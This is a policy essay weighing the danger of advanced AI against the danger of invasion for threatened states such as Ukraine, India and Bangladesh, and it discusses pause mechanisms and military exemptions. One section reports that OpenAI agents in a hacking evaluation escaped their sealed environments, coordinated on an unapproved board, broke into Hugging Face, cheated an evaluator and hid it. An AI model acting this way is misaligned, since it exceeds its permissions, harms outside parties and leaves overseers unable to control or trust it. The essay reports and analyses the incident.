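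Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, put more hope in cooperation. They warn the United States that it could lose a race with China, set off a war, or lose control of the technology. They think a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into fighting. If they are right, slowing the race would make Taiwan safer from both AI and invasion, so Taiwan would not have to rank the two dangers. Slowing the race would help Ukraine less, because Russia did not invade to win a race to superintelligence.

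Some people with the same fear conclude instead that America should race ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Countries that depend on American protection may find this argument attractive. Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes China will not attack first and that Washington will want to use its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest.

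People who hold this view also point out that no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Enemies could similarly share methods for keeping AI under control. A threatened state could support this kind of caution without giving up any of its drones.

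The shared-danger argument can give a country reason to want caution from others without giving it reason to be cautious itself. Ukraine builds no frontier models, so it is in its interest to press the companies that do, and their governments, while keeping its own weapons. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) urges every country that wants to protect its citizens to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research and shut out firms that fail basic safety requirements. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks. A country without frontier AI could use access to its market as leverage, but one that needs American models for its cyber defence would hesitate to ban the companies that make them.

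Aguirre also notes that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring, on 21 September 2026, that humans must keep control of AI. A declaration is easy to adopt, but these two governments evidently did not see their borders with Russia as a reason to leave the matter to others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026 both arguments relied mainly on theory and laboratory tests. Their supporters now cite an incident that summer, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* explains that some of the tasks were practically impossible as set, so the agents looked for other ways to pass. They found a way to communicate, divided up the work and reached the open internet, where many went to Hugging Face to look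 for anything that would help.

A later investigation by the research institute METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. Hugging Face had already reported an intrusion by then. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

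The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI nevertheless called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The most authoritative assessment so far comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. The panel published its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief finds that no human directed the individual steps, and that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said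 that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system.

The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. More gravely, it concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure can spread across borders. This is close to the shared-danger argument, but the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

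Experts who accept these facts interpret them differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and that significant losses of control were already happening. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2025 that AI was a normal technology, admitted that companies' controls were worse than they had expected and that agents had become better at exploiting them. But they did not think humans were losing control of AI in general, because the agents were still trying to do the tasks they had been given, people could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

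John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was more dismissive, telling Anadolu in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* that OpenAI had always had an interest in hyping its systems' capabilities. That is a fair reason to distrust the company's own account, but it does not account for METR's findings or the intrusion Hugging Face reported. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got out of tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute caught one using fake accounts that mimicked real people.

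Russell is right if losing control means operators can no longer reliably direct or constrain a system, which is part of the panel's definition. The incident shows that this can happen without anyone intending it, that outsiders can be the victims, and that the operator may be slow to notice. It does not show that the agents could have resisted a determined effort to stop them, let alone killed anyone. OpenAI could address part of the problem by improving ordinary security, without slowing development. The case for pacing would be much stronger if agents began to defeat serious attempts to contain them.

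### A ranking from India

India has fought wars with both Pakistan and China, which have nuclear weapons and share disputed borders with it. In *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, R. Jagannathan (2026), a senior Indian journalist writing in Business Standard, nevertheless considers AI the greater worry. He argues that no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945 and that even rogue states probably would not unless they faced annihilation, whereas AI is spreading without comparable restraint. He cites the Hugging Face attack and doubts that China would disclose a similar failure. He wants global regulation even stronger than the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

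His column supports the view less strongly than its title suggests. He compares AI with the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and he hardly discusses an attack on India. Much of his case is about lost jobs, online fraud and the debts of AI companies, none of which threatens humanity's existence. His confidence in deterrence is also open to question. Rendall and colleagues use nuclear weapons as an example of complacency, since states act as if deterrence will work forever just because it has worked so far.

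Jagannathan ranks AI as the greater danger but does not ask India to hold back. His practical advice is close to that of people who put national survival first. He thinks that global regulation is unlikely and that India therefore has no option but to build technology it controls. He also says Iran was right to build its own deterrents against stronger enemies.

### A disputed probability against a certain war

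The main objection to this view is that the war in Ukraine is certain, while an AI catastrophe is a guess. The UN panel would not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group that has ranked this risk first since 2016, thinks a global catastrophe could come within one to ten years, while Thickstun sees no sign that AI is running away from anyone. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of.

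Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They cite the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in a 2023 review that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. It may also be impossible to wait for certainty. A country at war learns from each attack and adapts, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may be only one chance to keep control of an AI that rapidly improves itself. Ukraine's defeat is also uncertain, even though the war is already happening.

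The reply is partly persuasive. If any chance above zero were enough, the same reasoning would justify unlimited sacrifices to prevent every imaginable disaster. The incidents of 2026 are evidence that the danger is more than imaginary, but they do not establish how likely it is.

A threatened state needs to know how much a given measure would change each risk, but it does not need an exact number. Suppose that pacing by all the leading developers made an AI catastrophe one percentage point less likely and the conquest of Ukraine half a point more likely. A Ukrainian government that thought only of its own people should accept this, since the death of everyone is at least as bad for them as conquest. If Ukraine alone gave up its AI-guided interceptors, the risk of an AI catastrophe would barely fall, so the government should refuse. These figures are invented to illustrate that the right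 choice depends on the measure and on who else takes part.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how scientists set a limit on risk before the first atomic test, which some of them feared might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the danger below that. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for an AI that improves itself. Those who want to build such an AI have the duty to attempt the calculation, and Ukraine is not among them.

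## The view that what counts as existential depends on a country's exposure

Some writers object that both of these rankings treat a danger as equally severe for every country, when an event that ruins one may only be a setback for another. They argue that whether a threat is existential depends on who is exposed to it and how well they could withstand it. Most of them write about the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but the same reasoning applies to a country at war.

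### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

The idea comes from the study of natural disasters. A strong earthquake kills nobody in an empty desert and may kill few people in a well-built city. Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this idea to the end of humanity in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2024), based on work they first presented in 2016. They treat existential risk as the product of three factors: hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is the external source of the danger. A vulnerability is a weakness in social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb. Exposure is how far, and in what ways, the hazard and the vulnerability meet.

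Rising seas are an expensive engineering problem for the Netherlands, but Tuvaluans could lose their country to them. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level, so it is heavily exposed, but it has dikes, pumps and the money to improve them. Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, consists of low coral islands with no higher ground to retreat to, and it has little money for defences.

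Nobody has units for the three factors, so multiplying them isn't a real calculation. But it shows that a country can reduce its risk without removing the hazard, by becoming less vulnerable or less exposed. Countries that build no frontier AI can control those two factors more easily than the hazard.

Liu and colleagues write about humanity as a whole and largely accept Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, but they object that researchers study too few of the ways one could happen. Asteroids, nuclear war and superintelligence get most of the attention, but a civilization could also collapse slowly as several weaknesses combined. Some of these weaknesses come from neglect, such as the world's dependence on a few staple crops, while governments maintain others on purpose, such as nuclear missiles kept ready to launch on a warning that could be false. Unemployment, cyberattacks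 and propaganda caused by AI would not end humanity, but they could damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer handle greater dangers. According to Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, the UN's disaster-risk office used the same three factors in a 2023 report on hazards that could escalate.

Proponents of this view concede that a few hazards are so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. An AI that could kill everyone, whatever anyone did to stop it, would be one of these hazards. The Dutch and the Tuvaluans would then be in equal danger, and the theory would add nothing to the argument that everyone shares the risk.

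The theory is more useful for the smaller disasters that AI could cause. A rich country at peace would probably recover from the takeover of the internet that Amodei feared. The same failure could threaten Ukraine's existence as a nation, because Ukraine has to coordinate its defence over networks and repair its power grid between attacks, and it could lose ground it never won back.

### Existential for whom?

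Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale apply the idea of existential risk to particular populations, rather than to humanity as a whole, in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the social effects of AI. They argue that people in the Global South already face military, economic and environmental dangers from AI as large and as morally serious as those that others predict from superintelligence.

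Their military example is the use of partly autonomous weapons by the United States and Israel in the Middle East and Africa, where strikes have killed civilians. They also cite a UN report that forces in Libya used weapons able to find targets on their own. Their economic example is the call-centre industry in countries such as the Philippines. Companies went from using chatbots less than 10 per cent of the time before the Covid pandemic to almost 25 per cent in 2021. The environmental harm comes from mining for AI's supply chain and from discarded electronics, much of which ends up in countries with weak regulators.

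These harms are real, but the essay does not establish that they are as large as extinction. A country that loses its call centres is poorer but still governs itself. Singh and Vale partly answer this objection with Bostrom's own definition, which also counts as existential a future in which humanity develops its technology fully but in a hopelessly flawed way. They think a world that handled superintelligence well while the South suffered ecological collapse and mass misery should qualify. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, similarly criticizes Bostrom for leaving out mass suffering that humanity would survive. The criticism is fair, but Bostrom's definition requires a flaw that is beyond repair, and governments can still do something about unemployment and electronic waste.

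Bangladesh is a stronger economic case. Its garment factories employ about 4 million people, earn more than 80 per cent of its export income and help pay for state schools and basic health care, according to Ajker Patrika's *বাংলাদেশ যে কারণে এশিয়ার উন্নয়ন মডেলের সর্বশেষ উদাহরণ হতে পারে*. The hazard is cheap automation, such as AI-guided cutting machines and sewing robots. Bangladesh is exposed because it depends so much on one industry, and vulnerable because it has a narrow tax base and no mature welfare system. Even without dismissing anyone, foreign companies could deprive Bangladesh of future tax revenue by building their next factories closer to their customers.

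The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in rich ones, according to The Business Times' *Wealthy nations fear AI, but Singapore embraces it*. Poorer countries are less exposed by this measure because most of their people do manual work. But the estimate covers only existing jobs and AI that does office work, whereas Bangladesh's problem would be robots and the loss of future jobs. Poorer countries also look less prepared, and so more vulnerable. The International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI gives rich economies an average of 0.68 and low-income countries 0.32, according to Vota (2026), in *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready*. A small shock could therefore do more harm in Bangladesh than a larger one in Singapore, though neither would necessarily threaten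 the state's existence.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Singh and Vale conclude that distant AI apocalypses distract from the dangers the South faces now. Others have said the same about AI in general. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* blames wealthy people in the North for trying to reduce future suffering while ignoring present suffering.

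This does not follow from the theory of vulnerability alone. It also requires that attention to one danger take attention away from the other, and whether it does is a factual question.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments on public opinion with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious the results would be.

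The items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants thought more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, readers of the extinction items rated the impact of present harms 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale, a possible sign of distraction, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with 4,800 people.

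Five headlines are a small amount of reading, and Singh and Vale were more worried about research agendas and money than about opinion polls. Some evidence on agendas and money comes from 2023, when interest in extinction by AI rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-4.

- President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, announced that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it quite comprehensive. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November is evidence the other way, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. An international summit has good reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders, however.
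- People searched Google for well-known AI ethics researchers and organizations as often as before or more often. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- Critics who concentrate on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. Three of them, including the linguist Emily Bender, saw sudden jumps around the time that warnings of extinction spread.
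- The Ford and MacArthur foundations gave large grants to groups that work on present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. The foundations may have decided on some of the grants before the warnings spread.
- Environmental policy offers a comparison, because climate change is the more distant danger and dirty air the more immediate one. Over three decades of growing concern about the climate, air pollution's share of deaths fell worldwide, but not in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

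None of this is strong evidence. Interest in AI of every kind was booming in 2023, which could have hidden a diversion of attention, and the statistical model's results hold only if nothing else influenced both kinds of search. Nearly all of the evidence on AI is American or British. The comparison with air pollution is the only one that covers poorer countries, and it is the least reassuring, although growing industry and traffic might explain the lack of progress there even if attention was not diverted.

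Warnings of extinction may also be too weak to displace many other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have not mobilized the public for long, whereas lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health problems raise concern about AI. If this is right, people who want frontier AI to slow down have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

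The distraction claim is therefore probably false of public opinion in the United States and Britain. It is more plausible for governments in the Global South, because a ministry with three officials working on AI cannot send them to every meeting, but nobody has tested it there. Even that ministry would have to decide how to use their time by asking how likely and how bad each danger is, and people who call extinction a distraction have usually already decided that it is very unlikely.

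Not all thinkers from the South see the two concerns as rivals. The Indian economist Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, takes the extinction warnings seriously and thinks Washington should seek an agreement with Beijing. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, he also wants to curb the concentration of wealth in technology companies, so for him the same firms are behind both the present and the future danger.

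### Is pessimism about AI a luxury?

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, also thinks that talk of doom reflects the concerns of comfortable people, but she emphasizes what poorer people have to gain. She says in D+C's *Why the Global South can’t afford tech pessimism* that pessimism is "a privilege for those who can afford to despair". Afghan women whom the Taliban have shut out of education can learn from a chatbot, as can children whose parents never went to school and cannot afford a tutor. The chatbot makes mistakes, but often they have no other help.

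Arora's *A Tech-Optimist Global South* gives more examples, including health workers in a poor district of Nairobi who use AI with cheap diagnostic tests. The largest is a forecast of when the monsoon will begin, which helps farmers decide what to plant and when. According to Latif's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026), a programme led by the United Arab Emirates texted the forecast to 38 million farmers in 13 Indian states in 2025. Cheap services like this are becoming more valuable because rich countries' development aid fell by 6 per cent in real terms in 2024 and probably by more in 2025. But Latif warns that donors could use impressive AI projects to deflect criticism for cutting aid, which AI cannot replace.

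Faizan (2026), a researcher at a security think tank in Islamabad, made a version of this argument in the South China Morning Post. He wrote that the Global South should not join the Western backlash against AI because it has not yet had the boom that caused the backlash. But he doesn't want less regulation. He thinks countries that adopt AI without building their own expertise and oversight could become dependent on foreign companies and serve as their testing grounds, as aid experts feared would happen to Ukraine. Arora also wants protection for children, personal data and the victims of deepfakes. Both object to hopelessness about AI, but their argument gives little support for abolishing safety rules.

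It is uncertain how much poor countries would gain from AI. The economists Daniel Björkegren, David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren simulated its effects and found that in half of their scenarios it widened the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40 per cent, according to e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba. Proč AI rozvojovému světu pomůže, i když bohatí utečou*. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that their model makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but gives farming no benefit. The monsoon forecasts support his point about farming. Everyone could also become richer even if the gap widened, so the simulation does not refute Arora.

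A bigger problem with the luxury argument is that it doesn't distinguish between slowing AI development and limiting access to AI. A slower pace at OpenAI or Anthropic would not shut down the specialized weather models that produce the monsoon forecasts, or take away existing chatbots. But if a company or government withheld a model from Kenya because it could not check how people there would use it, a clinic in Nairobi could lose a tool for which it had no substitute.

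The argument also accounts for only one effect of poverty. People with bad schools and few doctors lose more when they go without a useful tool, but they also lose more when a technology fails, because they have less to fall back on.

### The case for more concern in the Global South

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) use the theory of vulnerability to argue that advanced AI deserves more attention. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they thought likely within five to ten years. They expect such systems to be especially harmful where institutions are weak, armed conflict recurs and exports depend on cheap labour.

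They describe six dangers. Highly capable AI could take away poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour, make wars more destructive, help dictators stay in power, manipulate people on an unprecedented scale and further subordinate local cultures. It could also escape its developers' control and kill many people, possibly everyone. A minister who thought extinction by AI absurd would still have five reasons to care how fast companies develop these systems and how carefully they test them.

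War is the danger most likely to destroy a state. Abungu and colleagues note that Africa had about 31 armed conflicts involving governments in 2020. If cheap drones that find their own targets reached both a government and the rebels it was fighting, an army with modern air defences could probably contain them. A government that barely controlled the roads outside its capital might fall, even without superintelligence. It would have equally good reasons to want strict limits on who can buy such weapons and to want the weapons for its own army. Ukraine is in this position.

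The paper also lists high trust in technology as a vulnerability. Arora sees this trust as a rational response to unmet needs. Both views can be right, since a person without a doctor may be wise to ask a chatbot about a fever and still be easier to deceive than someone who can get a second opinion. The paper's main weakness is that it describes how things could go wrong without estimating how likely they are, so a finance minister could not use it to choose between an AI safety office and a vaccination campaign.

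Joanna Wiaterek and Jared Perlo argue in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (2025) that governments don't have to choose between safety and development. In their view, people adopt AI only if they trust it, and they trust it more when its safeguards suit local conditions. Trained staff and sound laws also help a country build its own AI industry. They advise poorer countries to fill gaps in the work of foreign safety institutes rather than copy it, for example by testing models in local languages and measuring AI's effects on informal work. Regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientists and speak for their members on catastrophic risks.

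They are persuasive about the long run and about this kind of work. A model that gives safe medical advice in English and dangerous advice in Hausa is both unsafe and useless to a Nigerian clinic. Their suggestion that investment in safety might in extreme cases bring exponential growth is speculative. Any single year also involves a trade-off, because an engineer who is testing models is not building a payment system. This trade-off is a reason to share the work among countries.

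The trade-off is smaller for frontier AI itself. Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that many of these governments are too indebted for expensive AI industrial policies and would do better to help businesses use the technology. Like Ukraine, such governments can ask for stricter tests abroad without holding back a frontier industry of their own.

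The luxury argument is the more defensible of the two conclusions, but only in a narrow form. Poorer countries have good reason to resist safety measures that take away useful tools or reserve them for rich countries. They have much less reason to oppose testing the next models or limiting how fast companies build them, since an accident with one of those models could harm poorer countries more than the country that built it.

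## The view that defence should be exempt while frontier AI is slowed

Slowing the development of new AI models is different from taking away useful tools, even in wartime. Some people would restrict only the few AI systems that could endanger everyone and leave threatened states free to defend themselves with the rest. Under this approach, Ukraine would not have to decide whether AI or invasion is the greater danger, because nobody expects interceptor drone software to threaten humanity's survival. But the approach works only if governments can tell the dangerous systems from the useful ones and keep them apart.

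Buterin's defensive acceleration is the best-known policy along these lines, although Buterin himself opposes an exemption for armies.

### Speeding up the defence

Buterin proposed the policy in an essay in November 2023 and restated it in *d/acc* (2025). His favourite example of easy defence is Switzerland, whose mountains made it so hard to conquer that it could manage without a strong central government. Where attack is easy, he expects constant conflict until the strongest party rules everyone. He therefore requires that the defence not depend on giving a central authority more power, which would rule out a surveillance system even if it caught every terrorist.

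He names four areas of defence. In physical defence, he thinks people underrate infrastructure that keeps working under attack, such as the satellite links that kept Ukraine online. Biological defence includes clean indoor air, fast tests and vaccines that any country can make. Cyber defence protects computers from people everyone agrees are attackers, such as thieves. Information defence deals with scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is. One example is Community Notes on the social network X, which adds a correction to a post only if users with different views find it helpful.

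Weapons have a small place in this plan. In 2023 Buterin accepted that American military technology was helping Ukraine defend itself, but he was uneasy about enthusiasm for such technology in general, because it seemed to require believing that the strongest military power would always be on the right side.

### A pause button for the world's computers

The 2023 essay did not explain how to slow down dangerous AI. Critics concerned with AI safety objected that superintelligence might be only six years away, too soon for better vaccines and safer software to protect anyone. Buterin found this the most convincing objection and answered it in *d/acc*. He would start with legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability is not enough, he wants the world to be able to cut its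 available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. He thinks even such a short pause could help, because people might achieve as much in a year of urgent work as in a century of complacent work.

Under Buterin's scheme, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that let it run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work for every machine or for none, so nobody could keep one company's or one army's data centre running while the others stopped. The scheme would not affect home computers. Buterin calls it a stopgap because he expects that laptops will probably be able to do in five years whatever supercomputers can do today.

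He chose the all-or-nothing design partly to prevent military exemptions. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of a catastrophe from superintelligence, because they make mistakes, are willing to do frightening things, and are exempted from safety rules by default. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario in which AI could kill everyone by 2030, he supports a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He expects militaries to push hard for an exemption and says "this must not be allowed". Under his plan, a drone's small onboard chip would keep running, but a defence ministry's supercomputer would stop with all the others.

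Buterin is also less eager than Amodei to slow down now. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that engineers and policymakers should instead build a pause button and save it for when the danger became more acute, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI*. This would put threatened states at little disadvantage in the meantime, but someone would have to recognize when a pause was needed before it was too late.

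### A Ukrainian version

In *The Shield Must Be Cheaper Than the Sword*, published by ZN.UA in August 2026, a commentator adapted the idea for a country at war. If an interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars and destroys a missile that costs a million, attacking becomes much less worthwhile. The example overstates the defender's advantage, since interceptors mostly hunt attack drones, which are far cheaper than such missiles, but a cheap interceptor helps against drones too. Buterin's doubts about relying on the strongest power also appealed to the commentator, because Ukraine has spent years waiting for other governments to decide how far it may fire their weapons.

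The commentator nevertheless had four reservations, one of which was about who would decide which technologies are defensive. If officials decided, the state would gain the kind of power Buterin fears, while the market would choose based on profit.

Another objection was that the pause button may be the most centralized instrument imaginable, and it is unclear who would hold it. Buterin's three signatures only partly answer this, because the hardware needs all three and any one of the signing bodies could stop the world's AI by refusing. If one of them worked like the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, Russia could shut down the data centres of Ukraine's allies during an offensive. This would also shut down Russia's own data centres, but it has fewer of them.

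The commentator gave most weight to a third reservation, that the same program steers both an interceptor towards a Shahed and a strike drone towards a column of vehicles. Whether it defends or attacks depends on who uses it and under what rules, so the law should regulate its use.

The last reservation was that a community of like-minded people cannot sign treaties or bear legal liability for the policy. This is the weakest of the four, because a government could adopt the policy and take responsibility for it.

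Despite these problems, the commentator thought Buterin's approach could be the most useful one for Ukraine. The article recommends legal limits on state surveillance and public money for defensive digital technologies, which companies cannot easily profit from if everyone may use them freely. It also recommends that Ukrainian law distinguish technologies by whether they favour attack or defence. That is hard to reconcile with the point about drones. If the same program serves both attack and defence, the law would have to classify uses rather than programs.

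### The exemption in European law

The commentator was responding to an AI law that Ukraine is drafting. In June 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation held the first meeting of a working group that is to write the law during the year and align it with the European Union's rules. Ukraine has good reason to follow those rules because it wants to join the EU. The commentator objected that the EU designed them for AI that recommends music and scores loan applications, whereas Ukrainian AI guides drones to lorries a hundred kilometres behind the front.

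The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, this exclusion covers private companies as well as armies. *Recital 24*, in the Act's preamble, bases the exclusion on the EU treaty's provisions on national security and defence, and treats public international law as the more suitable framework for military matters.

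The exclusion covers both systems designed exclusively for these purposes and civilian systems that an army uses exclusively for them, even without modification. An army could therefore adopt a civilian chatbot exclusively for these purposes, and the Act would not govern that use, though it would still protect the company's civilian customers. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, summarizes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering systems designed exclusively for these purposes.

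National security is harder to define than war. Legal scholars warn in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* that national security is difficult to distinguish in practice from public security, which is not exempt. If officials in Kyiv used the same cameras to find Russian saboteurs and shoplifters, the cameras would serve both purposes. A country under attack has many such systems, and its security services would have an incentive to describe all of them as defence.

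If Ukraine copies the exclusion, its new law will not hinder the army as the commentator fears, but it will not set any rules for the army either. The exclusion also has no size limit, so a defence ministry that trained the world's most powerful model purely for its own use would be outside the Act, even though this is the project Buterin would most want to stop.

### Can frontier AI and military AI be kept apart?

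Interceptor and strike drones share software, which is a problem for anyone who wants to exempt only defence. It matters less for the broader compromise of slowing only frontier AI, because neither drone needs a frontier model and a government could exempt both. The exemption would then cover attack as well as defence, and Russia's strike drones would benefit from it as much as Ukraine's.

Civilian technology that spreads into armies is more troublesome. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink explain in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025), a report for a Stockholm peace research institute, that many commercial drones can now navigate by themselves and track people or objects. The market leader, the Chinese company DJI, opposes any use of its drones as weapons, but this has not prevented their use on a massive scale in the war in Ukraine and other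 conflicts.

General-purpose models are spreading in the same way. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by the UN's disarmament research institute, gives examples from three countries. The Chinese arms maker Norinco has shown a combat vehicle that runs on a model from the AI company DeepSeek. France has an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral, starting with areas such as maritime surveillance and expanding into intelligence and cyber operations. American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then the leader of Venezuela, although nobody has confirmed how they used it.

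Yet the same study describes Russia's battlefield software as separate tools for particular tasks. One program extracts coordinates from drone video, another calculates range and firing data for artillery, and a third maps the positions of units. Drone operations account for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war, and cheap commercial drones and open-source software have driven much of this. None of it obviously requires a frontier model. The separation therefore seems to hold fairly well for weapons at the front but much less so for intelligence, planning and cyber operations, which draw on the general abilities that frontier developers are trying to improve.

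Any rule about who may have these models also has political effects. Boulanin and colleagues warn that openly available models could help more countries catch up in military AI, but could also help malicious users. Restricting the models could instead make weaker states feel inferior and turn to other disruptive ways of exercising power. Both outcomes are plausible. An open model makes Ukraine less dependent on American companies, but Russia can download it too.

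### Does AI favour attack or defence?

If AI made attack easier than defence in every field, speeding up defensive uses would only delay defeat. Buterin is optimistic about defence. In *My response to AI 2027*, he estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, that telling infected people quickly so that they isolate could cut it to a third, and that stronger immune defences could reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so each case would then cause at most about one more, and the disease would struggle to spread. However, the three factors are guesses, and a designed pathogen could be worse than measles.

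He is also hopeful about computer security. An attacker who is the only one with a superhuman bug-finder will find many ways in. But if developers have one too, they can find the bugs before releasing their software, and the attacker's advantage disappears.

Otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, are less confident, because a defender has to protect many weak points and an attacker needs only one. A defensive AI would also have to obey the law, while a hostile one could steal money or take over other people's computers. If success in one field, such as biological weapons, were enough for a takeover, strong defences in other fields would not help. They recommend layering several imperfect defences and conclude that the balance varies by field and remains uncertain. Like Buterin's piece, theirs contains arguments rather than measurements, and they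 wrote it partly with AI. Seth Herd, who commented on it, thinks such defences could work against AI of roughly human ability but would last only months or years against one that could out-invent people.

For threatened states, these disagreements matter most in cyber defence. If Buterin is right that the advantage depends on who has the better bug-finder, Ukraine's defenders need models close to the frontier, and the compromise would slow the development of those models. It would also delay the attackers' tools, as long as Russia could not get better ones elsewhere. Ukraine would then have at least as much reason to ask for early access to each new model as for faster development.

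### Limits by size and limits by use

Supporters of the compromise can reply that the law can set one limit on how much computing power a developer uses to train a model and another on what people do with the model. The law would then not have to classify software as civilian or military, or as offensive or defensive.

A limit on the size of AI models would cover the largest ones but not the small ones used in drones. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains a mild version, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. But developers learn to train capable models with less computing power and money. A failed Californian bill, SB-1047, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Buterin points out in *d/acc* that DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.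 He prefers to control the hardware because an AI's abilities have depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. But if he is also right that laptops catch up with supercomputers in about five years, any fixed limit will eventually either miss dangerous models or start to cover the army's ordinary software. Governments would have to keep revising the limit, and might have to do so during a war, since Ukraine's has already lasted almost five years.

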